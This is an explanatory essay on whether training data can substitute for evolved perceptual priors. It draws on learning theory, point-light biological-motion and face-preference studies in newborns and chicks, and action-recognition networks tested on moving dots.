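# Can training data replace evolved perceptual priors in robust vision?

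## What is a perceptual prior, and what would it take for data to replace one?

A perceptual prior is a bias in what a visual system attends to, or in how it interprets its input, that exists before the experience in question. For example, newborn babies, who have seen almost nothing, look longer at some sights than at others. A prior is evolved if natural selection produced it and it does not depend on the individual's own visual learning. In computer vision, engineers usually take a neural network, a program of many simple connected units, set the strengths of its connections (its weights) at random, and adjust them on images or video until its outputs are correct. With enough images, such networks recognise ordinary objects well. It is less clear whether images alone can enable them to handle sights unlike any in their training data, as evolved priors may help an animal handle sights unlike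 any it has met.

Psychologists often study motion perception with point-light displays, films in which a moving body appears only as dots, usually at its joints. Gunnar Johansson introduced them in 1973 by filming an actor who wore small lights on the joints. A single frame looks like a meaningless scatter of dots, but when the frames play in sequence, people see a human being doing something in particular, even if the film lasts less than a tenth of a second. *Perception of Human Motion* (Blake and Shiffrar, 2007) reviews evidence that people can also tell the walker's sex and sometimes identity, or judge the weight of an object from the way someone lifts it. People still see a walker when noise dots far outnumber the dozen or so on the body.

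The impression of a whole figure weakens or disappears when the display is turned upside down. Telling people beforehand that the figures will be inverted does not help. With practice they can learn to detect an inverted walker, but they do it by watching for conspicuous clusters of dots, without seeing a whole figure. So people seem to bring to the display an expectation about biological motion, the pattern of movement characteristic of a living animal, and this expectation is specific to upright figures.

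Hardly anyone in such an experiment has practised on dots, so it is a zero-shot test, meaning a test on a kind of stimulus or task without prior training on it. The expectation could still be learned rather than evolved, because an adult in Johansson's laboratory had watched people walk for decades and could have learned from them what walking looks like. Blake and Shiffrar report that children get steadily better at identifying point-light figures between the ages of three and five, which fits both learning and maturation. To tell an evolved prior from a learned one, researchers need subjects who have seen very little, or whose whole visual history they control.

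### Why every learner has a bias

Machine learning has a broader term, inductive bias, for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when the training data fit both. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces it with rats and pigeons. A rat that eats a new food and then feels sick will avoid that food. But it does not learn to avoid food that is followed by an electric shock, even after many repetitions, or to connect a sound with nausea. A machine fed B. F. Skinner's hungry pigeons at regular intervals whatever they did, and each bird kept repeating what it happened to be doing when the food first came. The rats learn better than the pigeons because they are biased towards ignoring some correlations.

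A learner needs some bias, meaning a restriction or preference, to generalise from the cases it has seen to new ones. A program that memorises its training examples and answers "no" to everything else gets a perfect training score, but if half of all new cases are really "yes", it gets half of the new cases wrong. In a neural network, the bias comes from the wiring and the training procedure as well as the starting weights. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images through the 2010s, apply the same small filters at every position in the picture, so what they learn about a cat on the left carries over to a cat on the right. Engineers built this property into the design, so the network doesn't have to learn it from data.

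Every network has inductive biases before training, so the phrase "training data against priors" is slightly misleading. The open question is whether those biases, combined with the data, lead to the same generalisations as an animal's evolved priors.

### When two rules fit the same pictures

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, separates the work of the data from the work of the prior. For two rules A and B and some data D:

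P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the data, and the last factor is the odds before seeing them. The factor between them, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the data are under each rule. If both rules fit the data equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so the prior alone determines which rule is favored.

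If every zebra in a training set has a zebra's outline and stripes, and every leopard has a leopard's outline and spots, a rule that classifies by shape and a rule that classifies by texture give the same correct answer on every image. Each image therefore multiplies the odds between the two rules by 1. A learner that starts out favouring shape 4 to 1 still favours it 4 to 1 after a million images, and the same is true of a learner that starts out favouring texture. When both are shown a leopard with stripes, the first favours "leopard" and the second favours "zebra", and the training images don't favour either answer.

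Either a bias towards shape or a few images in which the cues conflict would settle whether a learner classifies by shape or by texture. If one label in twenty is wrong, the shape rule and the texture rule each give probability 0.95 to the label they predict and 0.05 to the other. A single image of a striped leopard labelled "leopard" then multiplies the odds for shape by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A learner that started at 100 to 1 in favour of texture is down to about 5 to 1 after one such image, and after two it favours shape by 3.6 to 1. Two images can therefore overturn a fairly strong prior, provided the cues conflict in both. The size of a training set is a poor guide to what a learner could have learned from it.

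Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran an experiment close to this example. They generated pictures of simple shapes in various textures and colours, made shape and texture agree perfectly in the training set, and trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the pictures. Then they fitted a simple linear read-out to the networks' upper layers to see which features it could recover. Shape was considerably easier to recover than texture, and when they paired shape with colour instead, colour was easier to recover than shape. The untrained networks, which had random weights and had seen no data, already showed the same order of colour, then shape, then texture.

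The order may not hold generally, because these pictures were artificial and networks trained on ordinary photographs often rely on texture where people rely on shape. A read-out also measures what a network represents, which may not be what it bases its answer on. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out the converse problem with pictures that have conflicting cues. The network's answer shows which cue dominates, but the other cue may still be present in the intermediate layers.

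In the zebra example, stripes are a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. An ideal Bayesian would drop the shortcut after seeing a couple of striped leopards, but real networks do not always favour the more predictive cue. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of binary digits containing an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and a hard one, which needed several. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. In some cases the networks suppressed it in favour of the easy feature, even though the easy feature predicted the label less well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes predictivity (how well a cue indicates the label) from availability (how readily a network picks the cue up). It finds that availability can outweigh predictivity, with deep networks relying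 on the available cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Two conflicting pictures would therefore be enough for an ideal Bayesian, but other learners would need at least that many and possibly more.

### What a bias is worth in examples

Learning theory makes the exchange between bias and data more exact. Let H be the set of rules a learner may choose from, and |H| the number of rules in it. Let ε be the error rate one will put up with, and δ the risk one will accept of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Then it is enough to have m examples, where

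m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that makes no mistakes on them has a true error of at most ε. *Lecture 24* (2025), notes from a University of Illinois course, states the bound in this form. To prove it, call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and gets m independent examples all right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

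With ε and δ both at 0.05, 338 labelled pictures are enough for 2^20 rules (about a million), and 199 are enough for 2^10 rules (about a thousand). Each halving of the number of rules reduces the number of pictures needed by roughly 14, so a prior that rules out all but one in a thousand of the candidates reduces it by 139.

The saving depends on several assumptions:

- The set of rules is finite, and someone fixed it before looking at the data.
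- One rule in the set is perfectly correct.
- The learner finds a rule that fits every training example.
- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the test cases come from the same distribution.

Learning takes many more examples if we don't assume that one of the rules is perfect. *Lecture 24* gives the bound for this case as m ≥ (1/2ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)), which guarantees that every rule's error on the sample is within ε of its true error. With the same settings, a million rules require 3,511 examples. If the prior excludes all the good rules, no number of examples will bring them back. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a general trade-off in which stronger prior assumptions make it easier to learn from further examples but make the learning less flexible.

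The formula does not give a useful estimate for a modern network. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with about 1.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, and it classified 89 per cent of test images correctly. If each weight takes 32 bits, the formula gives about 280 million examples for that error rate. The network needed far fewer because training does not treat every setting of the weights as an equal candidate. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measured a learner's bias on its "effective hypothesis space", the rules it actually considers for a given kind of target and size of sample. He used the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension rather than the number of rules. This dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into yes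 and no in every possible way. For rules of the form "between this size and that size" it is two, because no interval can include the smallest and largest of three objects and leave out the middle one. A lower dimension means a stronger bias, so the learner needs fewer examples.

For unfamiliar input, the assumption that matters is the last on the list, that test cases come from the training distribution. *Lecture-06*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, lists it among the premises of the theory. The guarantee therefore does not apply to out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which differs from the training data in a way the training data did not cover. In the zebra example, if the training distribution contains no striped leopards, the texture rule can meet the bound with a true error of zero on that distribution and still get every striped leopard wrong.

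For a small sample, rare conflicts between cues are nearly as bad as no conflicts. If one image in a thousand has conflicting cues, a sample of 338 has about a 71 per cent chance of containing none. A million images at the same rate would contain around a thousand. Scale therefore helps by including unusual cases, but those cases are then no longer out of distribution. To replace a prior, data would also have to determine how to interpret cases that nobody collected, as a bias does, rightly or wrongly.

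### Evolution as an earlier search

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that animals' biases suit the world so well because they also come from data, though not the individual's own. Spiders hatch ready to hunt and colts walk within hours of birth, which leaves no time to learn from a large training set. On his account, evolution is an outer loop of optimisation that runs over generations, around an inner loop of learning within a lifetime, and both extract regularities from the world. Supervised learning in engineering has to do the work of both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be an equally accurate, or inaccurate, name for it.

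The outer loop has to pass on its results through a genome, which is too small to list the brain's connections. In Zador's calculation, the human genome has about 3 × 10^9 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and can hold no more than about 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than a thousand connections each, or 10^14 in total. Specifying the target of one connection among 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or around 460,000 gigabytes. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more (these round figures give slightly less). Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, later used a smaller genome of roughly 10^9 bits, counted only the cortex, and estimated a shortfall of five to six orders of magnitude.

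The genome can contain rules for growing a human brain, but not a wiring diagram of it. A list of connections could be enough for a worm with 302 neurons, but a mammal needs something more compressed. Zador thinks this compression may be an advantage, because a short set of rules has no room for the incidental details of particular cases and is more likely to capture what holds generally.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea by training a network to read handwritten digits alongside a much smaller network, the "genome", that output the strength of the connection between any two units of the large one. They repeatedly trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to its weights, and rebuilt the large one from the small one's output. In the end, the small network's parameters, about 2,000 in all, generated some 600,000 weights, a 322-fold compression. The rebuilt network read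 94 per cent of digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98 per cent after full training, so a small prior can evidently be strong.

The compressed prior did not always help on new tasks. A network rebuilt from the digit genome learned to classify pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one with random weights. In the transfer from CIFAR-10 photographs to house numbers, compressing the first two layers helped, and more so than copying them directly, but compressing the final layers made things worse. Compression seems to yield a useful prior when the original task is rich enough, and then mostly in the early layers.

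One objection to calling any of this learning from data is that selection has no labels. Zador grants that its only signal is the number of offspring an individual leaves, a single figure for a whole life that depends on digestion and luck as well as eyesight. Selection also acts only on the wiring rules, whereas training adjusts connections directly. The digit "genome" was a much easier case because it was optimized with labelled images and gradient descent, the standard method of nudging weights towards a smaller error. So we cannot convert hundreds of millions of years of ancestors into an equivalent number of labelled photographs and conclude that a large enough data set matches evolution.

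Natural selection rewarded whatever helped animals survive, including in bad light, with predators half hidden, and when some errors did great harm. Training, by contrast, rewards agreement with the labels on a collection of pictures. To replace an evolved prior, data must contain the situations that made the prior useful, and the training signal must give those situations enough weight. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) considers the related case of language models. It argues that they lack core knowledge (early and possibly inborn systems for representing things such as objects, agents, number and space), that their design doesn't prevent them from acquiring it, and that synthetic training data made for the purpose could supply it. On that view, data can supply a prior, but only if someone knows which prior is missing and designs the data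 around it.

### Four tests of replacement

"Replace" can mean several things, and a model may manage one without the others. The least demanding test is whether the model matches people's accuracy on new images from the same source as the training data. The sample bound applies only to this test. Both the shape rule and the texture rule pass it.

Matching human zero-shot generalisation is much harder. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, trained models to recognise actions in ordinary video and then tested them on point-light versions. People needed no training on the dots, while existing models scored slightly above chance. However, the test's reliability depends on how well the tester knows the training set. If a model was trained on a large part of the web, its data may well have included point-light films, and its success would then come from that exposure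 rather than zero-shot generalisation.

A third test is whether the trained system can learn from as little data as an animal does. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question a second would need nearly four months without sleep to collect as many. The comparison depends on whether the animal's data includes its ancestors' experience. If it does, animals need a great deal of data too. Counting only the individual's lifetime makes sense for someone who has to gather the data today, but it credits the animal with an advantage it inherited rather than learned. Initial performance and learning speed also need to be measured separately. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Shuvaev and colleagues, the compressed genome let the network begin at a higher score but did not make it learn any faster from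 there.

The last requirement is that the model makes the same pattern of errors as people. Two observers who are each right on 90 per cent of images will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of them even if their mistakes are unrelated, so only agreement above that level is evidence of a shared way of seeing. Researchers call this extra agreement "error consistency". Point-light displays allow a simpler check, because people do much worse when the film is turned upside down. A model that does equally well either way up may be the better action recogniser, but it is not relying on the expectation that people rely on. It will make different mistakes from people, and good scores on the films that people find easy do little to predict where.

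## What do newborns attend to before they have learned to see?

Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks have seen so little that visual learning can explain few of their preferences. Researchers infer what they see from where the babies look and where the chicks walk.

### What a longer look can mean

In a preferential-looking test, a baby faces two displays side by side while a camera records its eyes. An observer who doesn't know which display is on which side then times how long the baby looks at each. If babies as a group clearly spend more than half of their looking time on one display, whichever side it is on, they must be able to tell the two apart. An even split doesn't show that they can't, since a baby may see a difference and not care about it. To check for that, researchers use habituation. They show one display until the baby loses interest, then switch to the other and see whether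 interest revives.

Newborns are difficult to test. In *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) found that only about one baby in three was alert enough to take part on the morning of the test. They tested 84 and had to drop 33: 11 whose gaze the observer could not make out, 15 who kept to one screen, and 7 who mostly looked elsewhere. Many samples in this field are even smaller, and a small sample can mislead about the direction of an effect as well as its size. *What's in a looking time preference?* discusses "sign errors", statistically significant results that point the wrong way by chance. If the true effect is half the size of the standard error (the typical chance error in a study's average), only about 8 per cent of studies will reach significance, and roughly one in eleven of those will have the direction wrong.

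Even a real difference in looking time is ambiguous. A baby may look longer at a display because it is attractive, surprising, or hard to take in. Researchers who study what infants know about objects usually interpret a long look as surprise, while those who study faces usually interpret it as preference. The same behaviour can support opposite conclusions unless the experimenter predicts the direction of the difference beforehand or has another measure.

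### Chicks that had never seen anything

Chicks can walk within hours of hatching, so researchers can measure what they approach instead of where they look. They can also be hatched in the dark, so that they have seen nothing before the test. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) reports an experiment that used both methods with 765 chicks. Two hours after hatching, each chick spent half an hour on a treadmill in a dark room, because earlier work had found such exercise crucial for inborn preferences to appear. It then spent six minutes in an 80-centimetre runway with a point-light display at each end, the first things it had ever seen. The researchers timed how long it stayed near each display. They compared eight pairs of displays, testing 95 or 100 chicks per pair and each chick only once.

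The main display was a walking hen, made of 13 dots on the joints of a real bird. The researchers made three others from the same number of dots, moving at the same average speed:

- In the rigid display, one frozen frame of the hen rotated like a solid object.
- In the random display, the dots wandered in arbitrary directions.
- In the scrambled display, each dot moved exactly as it did in the walking hen, but from a starting position one centimetre up, down, left or right of its proper place.

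The chicks preferred both the walking hen and the scrambled hen to the rigid and random displays, but they did not prefer the walking hen to the scrambled one. A walking cat, though a predator of chicks, attracted them as much as the walking hen did.

Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that chicks approach semi-rigid motion, in which some dots, such as two on the same bone, stay a fixed distance apart while their distance from other dots changes. This explanation fits the hen and the cat better than the scrambled hen. Scrambling shifted each dot in one of four directions chosen at random, so about three in four pairs of dots were shifted in different directions. When this happens to two dots on the same leg bone, the distance between them no longer stays fixed as the leg swings. The scrambled hen therefore lost most of its semi-rigidity, but chicks were just as attracted to it, which suggests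 that they were responding to the motion of individual dots.

### Two-day-old babies and the walking hen

Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008), in *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby*, showed the same kind of film to human newborns. A two-day-old may have seen people walking but is very unlikely to have seen a hen. According to National Geographic's *Newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move*, the team tested 18 babies. After the babies had habituated to either the hen or the random dots, they looked more at the other one. When they saw both at once, they spent about two-thirds of their looking time on the hen. They also looked longer at an upright hen than at an upside-down one.

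The babies might have preferred the hen to the random dots only because its motion was organised. *The processing of social stimuli in early infancy* (Simion, Di Giorgio and colleagues, 2011), a later chapter from the same laboratory, raises this objection and describes follow-up experiments. Newborns also preferred the walking hen to a rigidly rotating one, which is just as organised. But they showed no preference between the walking hen and the scrambled hen, even though a habituation test found that they could tell them apart. So babies and chicks have much the same bias, and in both it seems to depend on the dots' individual movements.

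One candidate for the cue is the way feet swing and fall under gravity. Adults can tell which way a scrambled walker is facing, and report seeing something alive, as long as the leg dots are upright. A bias towards this cue would explain why turning the hen upside down matters to newborns but scrambling it does not. It would also mean that newborns do not yet share adults' expectation of a whole body in point-light displays, which the newborns' preference does not require.

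### Longer looks at the wrong dots

Méary and colleagues got a result that seems to go the other way. They showed four-day-olds a single dot travelling round a closed path. When a person draws a curve, the hand slows down in the tight bends, and its speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of the bend:

v ∝ r^(1/3)

The ellipse was 0.3 times as high as it was wide. At that shape, this "two-thirds power law" makes the dot move about 3.3 times as fast along the flat sides as round the ends. On a circle, it makes the speed constant. For the non-biological films, the researchers swapped the timings, so the dot moved round the ellipse at a constant speed and repeatedly sped up and slowed down on the circle. A baby that simply preferred steady or unsteady motion would therefore have favoured the biological film for one shape and the non-biological film for the other.

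The 51 babies in the final sample looked at the non-biological dot for an average of 26.1 seconds, or 56 per cent of their looking time, and at the biological one for 20.5 seconds. The effect explained about 4 per cent of the variance and was statistically clear only in the first half of the test. Méary and colleagues suggest that the babies looked longer at the unnatural motion because it violated an expectation or was harder for their eyes to follow.

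The surprise explanation would reconcile this result with the walking hen, because in both cases newborns would be sensitive to how living things move. But if a longer look at the hen counts as attraction and a longer look at the non-biological dot counts as surprise, almost any difference in looking time between biological and non-biological motion can count as evidence of an inborn sensitivity. The chick results are less ambiguous, because a bird that stays close to a display for much of six minutes is more plausibly attracted than surprised. No one has such a measure for the single dot, so the experiment shows at most that four-day-olds can tell the two motions apart.

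In *Newborns' perception of approach and withdrawal from biological movement*, Roberti, Addabbo and colleagues (2024) showed 24 newborns a point-light person and a scrambled version, each either approaching or receding, one film at a time. Overall, the babies looked at the person and the scrambled dots for about the same time. They looked at the approaching person for 14.5 seconds and the receding one for 10.0, but they also looked at the receding scrambled dots for 14.5 seconds. The researchers interpret this as an early predisposition towards social closeness. It is hard to see why such a predisposition would make receding scrambled dots as interesting as an approaching person, and the researchers say they can only speculate about it.

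### How the preference changes by the age of two

If the newborn bias simply grew into the adult ability, it should get steadily stronger. Sifre, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion*, followed 116 infants from 2 to 24 months. The infants watched point-light films of an actor playing games such as peek-a-boo, each shown beside the same film upside down and in reverse.

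| Age in months | Share of looking at the upright figure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46.5% (no preference) |
| 3 | 56.4% |
| 4 | 53.8% (just short of significance) |
| 5 | 55.4% |
| 9 | 56.6% |
| 15 | 61.8% |
| 24 | 64.1% |

The two-month-olds provided at least as much usable viewing time as the older infants, so they were not inattentive. Sifre and colleagues suggest that a reflex-like newborn bias, which depends on older structures beneath the cortex, is replaced at about two months by a more flexible preference built on experience. However, they did not test newborns, so the dip at two months comes from combining separate studies. The newborn studies used silent films of hens, while theirs used films of people with a soundtrack. The two-month result also comes from 33 infants, and its confidence interval of 39.8 to 53.2 per cent is consistent with a small preference.

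The trend also depends on the comparison display. Lisboa, Basso and colleagues (2022), in *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, compared a point-light walker with its scrambled version. Three-month-olds preferred the walker, but five- and seven-month-olds had no preference. The samples were small, with usable data from only 17 of 27 three-month-olds. In earlier habituation studies, however, five-month-olds could tell a whole walker from one cut at the waist with the halves set side by side, and three-month-olds could not. An infant's ability can therefore improve while its preference disappears, which makes looking time a poor measure of what an infant can recognise.

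### Faces: a template or a taste for top-heavy patterns?

In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu showed newborns a schematic face and versions with the features moderately or severely out of place. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) note in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* that the babies preferred the natural arrangement, although all the patterns were symmetrical and equally bright. Other researchers have since repeated the basic result many times. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) report in *Face detection mechanisms* that newborns show the bias as early as a few minutes after birth.

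Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed an influential explanation in 1991. In their theory, a mechanism beneath the cortex called CONSPEC, which needs no learning, turns the baby towards anything laid out roughly like a face, with three dark blobs in a triangle, two above one, on an oval background. CONSPEC cannot tell one person from another, or even a person from a monkey. A learning system in the cortex, CONLERN, takes over at about two months and learns particular faces from those CONSPEC has made the baby look at. Research on chicks gives some support for this division. Damage to several regions of the forebrain impairs a chick's learning about objects it sees, but Rosa Salva and colleagues knew of no case where such damage had removed the initial attraction to other birds.

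Simion's laboratory in Padua has argued that newborns need no representation of a face to prefer faces. On this account, they prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, perhaps because they see better in the upper part of the visual field, and faces are top-heavy. The laboratory tested this account against the idea that newborns have a face template. Newborns preferred abstract shapes with more elements at the top to the same shapes upside down. When a face-like pattern and a jumbled one had equally many elements in the upper half, the preference for the face disappeared. When a photograph of a real face appeared beside a scrambled face with more features in its upper half, the babies preferred the scrambled face, although a face template should have led them to prefer the real one.

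By three months the preference reverses, and infants prefer the real face. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, take this as a sign that three months of seeing faces have tuned a general bias into a specific one. They also describe a computer model, tested through a robot's cameras, that responds to patterns that match in the two eyes' images. The model produced a newborn-like preference for faces without containing any description of a face.

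The main evidence against a purely top-heavy bias comes from experiments that reverse a pattern's light and dark parts. Teresa Farroni and colleagues found in 2005 that this reversal removed newborns' preference for an upright face-like pattern. Reversal leaves just as many elements at the top, so a top-heavy bias should have persisted. A preference for dark eyes and mouth on a lighter surface, as in a face under daylight, would explain the change. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that a missing preference proves little, and that reversal may make the features harder to separate from the background.

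Kobylkov and Vallortigara add brain recordings. Babies one to four days old produced an electrical response to face-like patterns that top-heaviness could not explain. In chicks that had never seen a face, some neurons responded strongly to three blobs in a face-like arrangement and much less to inverted or lopsided versions. However, these recordings measure brain responses rather than behavioural preferences, and they do not explain why babies looked longer at the scrambled face. Chicks may also respond differently from babies, because in an earlier behavioural experiment chicks approached face-like patterns regardless of how many features were in the upper half.

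Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue against accounts without a face template on the grounds that they would now need separate filters for top-heaviness, contrast, symmetry, outline shape and more. Needing so many filters also narrows the practical difference between the two kinds of account, because a set of general filters that few things other than a face can pass would steer a baby's eyes much as a crude template would.

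Rosa Salva and colleagues gave 13 human newborns and 40 chicks nearly the same test, using a colour photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled image with the same colours and the same mix of fine and coarse detail. The babies spent 78 per cent of their looking time on the face. The chicks, which had lived alone in lit cages and had never seen a face of any kind, spent 71 per cent of their choice time beside it, and 29 of the 40 went to it first. The samples are small, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 67 to 89 per cent for the babies and 60 to 82 for the chicks, but both results are well above chance. The test rules out colour and the mix of fine and coarse detail as explanations. It can't distinguish between a template and a set of general biases, because the scrambled image contained no objects and no top-heavy arrangement as an alternative to the face.

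### Could experience before birth explain the biases?

A two-day-old baby has already had time to learn from what it sees. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, and they can only have learned what she looks like since birth. Perhaps they learn about faces in general just as quickly. Rosa Salva and colleagues did not find that older newborns preferred the face more strongly, but they tested only 13 babies, too few to detect a modest trend, and all were at least a day old.

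The dark-hatched chicks are the best answer, because they had no visual experience in the egg or after hatching. They had, however, moved about inside the egg and exercised on the treadmill. In related experiments, chicks came to prefer a stuffed hen over a red box a few hours after they had exercised, been handled or heard a hen's calls. Half an hour of walking in the dark contains no information about what a hen looks like, so it could trigger the preference but not teach it. A chick might still learn something about the rhythm of legs from moving its own, but it would then have to recognise that rhythm in 13 dots the first time it saw them. It is even harder to imagine how a preference for faces could be learned this way.

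Human evidence from before birth is much weaker. In 2017, Vincent Reid and colleagues shone three points of light through the abdomens of women in the last third of pregnancy. They reported that the fetuses turned their heads more often towards a face-like triangle than towards an inverted one. Anne Scheel and colleagues replied in 2018 that the study had substantial methodological and statistical problems. Living tissue also scatters light, so the three points may not have reached the fetus as separate points. Some reviews still cite the result without mentioning the dispute. If the finding held up, it would be strong evidence against learning, since there are no faces to see in the womb. The case for an unlearned bias does not depend on it, though for humans that case relies heavily on evidence from chicks, and from monkeys that preferred faces to objects after being raised without seeing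 faces.

The chicks' biases meet the definition of an evolved prior because they precede visual experience and lead the bird towards what it needs. The babies' biases probably do too, though a few days of looking at people may already have sharpened them.

### A bias that chooses what to learn from

These biases are not very selective. Chicks are as attracted to a walking cat as to a walking hen, and in other experiments they found a stuffed polecat as appealing as a stuffed hen. Newborn babies, in several experiments, did not prefer human faces to monkey faces. Such a crude detector would be useless for identifying a parent. Vallortigara and colleagues think that it directs the chick towards the right kind of object, and that the chick then becomes attached to a particular one through imprinting, a rapid form of learning. The bias relies on a shortcut that works in the nest where it evolved,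 because the nearest walking thing to a new chick is usually its mother. If it were a cat, the same bias would lead the chick to attach itself to the cat.

What babies learn afterwards depends on whom they see. Newborns show no preference among faces of different ethnic groups, but by three months they look longer at faces from the group around them. At six months they can tell both individual monkeys and individual people apart, but by nine months they have become worse at telling monkeys apart. The early bias helps ensure that babies get the experience they need to learn these details.

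A newborn's bias toward faces changes which images it sees, unlike a preference for shape over texture, which affects how it interprets them. If a baby at home divided its looking between a face and another object as the babies in the laboratory did, it would look at the face for 780 of every 1,000 seconds, compared with 500 for a baby with no preference. The real difference is probably smaller because conditions at home differ from those in the laboratory, but it accumulates over months. A baby that looks at people also gives them a reason to stay and respond.

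Selection can matter most for rare cases. In the earlier example, the learner saw 338 images, and conflicting cues occurred in one image per thousand. If a bias made the learner three times as likely to look at such images, the chance of seeing none would fall from about 71 per cent to about 36 per cent. The bias would also violate the sample bound's assumption of independent draws, because what the learner sees next would depend on where it chooses to look.

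A network trained on a fixed set of pictures doesn't choose what it sees. But someone chose the pictures, and people tend to photograph and film what they find worth looking at, including many faces. The data may therefore already reflect some of the selection that an attentional prior performs for a baby. It will still leave out many things a baby would have looked at, because no photographer bothered to record them.

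## Can models trained on ordinary video recognise a body from moving dots?

Newborn babies prefer some patterns of moving dots to others, but they don't yet seem to see a whole body in them. Adults see one, after years of watching people move. Networks trained to name the actions in ordinary video also learn from people moving, often in hundreds of thousands of clips. If that experience is enough, they should still be able to name an action when the video shows only the dots.

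### From people to dots

Han and colleagues tested this using ordinary videos of ten actions that depend little on props or scenery. They located the joints with a pose-tracking program and showed only those, as white dots. In other versions they varied the number of dots from 5 to 26, cut the video to three or four frames, shuffled or reversed the frames, or compared camera angles. The test had 62,656 videos in 24 conditions, and 88 people recruited online gave usable answers. Standard action-recognition networks did about as well as people on the ordinary videos but, unlike people, got much worse with fewer dots.

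Six standard networks did very badly on a larger set of 60 actions, called NTU RGB+D 60. All six were pre-trained on a big collection of human-action videos. They learned the 60 actions from ordinary film and then had to name them from six dots. They were right 2 to 7 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 1.7 per cent. The researchers' own network, the Motion Perceiver, reached 20 per cent. There is no human score for comparison because the 88 people took only the ten-action tests. On the ten actions, the Motion Perceiver named 69 per cent correctly from six dots, which was still well behind people, though an enlarged version came close to them.

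In one condition, the dots jumped to new random places along the limbs in every frame, so no dot's path followed the movement of a limb. People could still recognise the actions, and the Motion Perceiver recognised about half of them with eight dots. Adults must therefore be using the sequence of postures as well as the paths of single dots, which seem to attract newborns.

None of the 24 conditions turned the figures upside down, so we can't tell from the results whether the Motion Perceiver relies on anything like the human expectation about upright bodies. For upright figures, its errors on individual films agreed with people's more closely than those of any other model in the comparison.

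### How the Motion Perceiver follows a limb

The Motion Perceiver learned from ordinary video, like the networks it beat, and had no pre-training on video. Unlike those networks, it passes only information about movement to its later layers. This information comes from optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved between two frames. Most programs estimate flow for single pixels, but Han and colleagues estimate it for patches, using a network already trained to describe patches of still photographs.

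Take a patch that covers a hand. The program compares its description with that of every patch in another frame and turns the similarities s into weights:

w_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

It then estimates where the hand is in that frame by averaging the positions of all the patches, using these weights. The flow is the change in this estimated position from one frame to the next. The constant τ is 0.001, so a patch whose similarity is just 0.01 higher than the next best gets about 22,000 times the weight, and in practice the program picks the best match.

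With 32 frames, each patch has 31 movements, each with a horizontal and a vertical part, for a total of 62 numbers. The network compares these numbers with six stored patterns of movement, which Han and colleagues call flow snapshot neurons. The patterns start out random. During training they compete to account for the movements in the videos, so each comes to represent a different typical movement. The later layers receive only six similarity scores per patch, which contain no colour or texture. The network repeats this with longer time steps to catch slower movements. A separate pathway adds up how far each patch has moved left, right, up and down, regardless of frame order.

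Han and colleagues then removed parts of the network. Without the snapshot pathway, accuracy on six dots fell from 69 to 43 per cent. Feeding the raw flow straight to the later layers gave 55 per cent, and using a single time step gave 58. The network normally reduces very small movements to almost zero because they are mostly noise. Without this component, it scored 42 per cent on dots, about as low as without the whole snapshot pathway. On ordinary video, it scored 96.7 per cent without the component and 96.5 with it, so those results alone would have given no reason to keep it.

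More varied training data did not help either. When Han and colleagues added shuffled and reversed clips to the training set, a common way to make networks more robust, accuracy on the moving dots fell to 58 per cent. Learning how a movement unfolds is less useful to a network that must give the same answer whatever the order of the frames.

### Motion energy

An older way to measure movement uses filters instead of matching patches or pixels. If we take the same row of pixels from each frame of a video and stack the rows beneath one another in order, a dot that stays still leaves a vertical line. A dot that moves right by one pixel per frame leaves a line at 45 degrees, and a faster dot leaves a flatter one. The line's slant shows the dot's speed and direction, and a filter can detect it in the same way that it detects a slanted edge in a photograph. The filter is a small block of weights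 that covers a few pixels and several frames, and it responds most strongly to lines with a particular slant.

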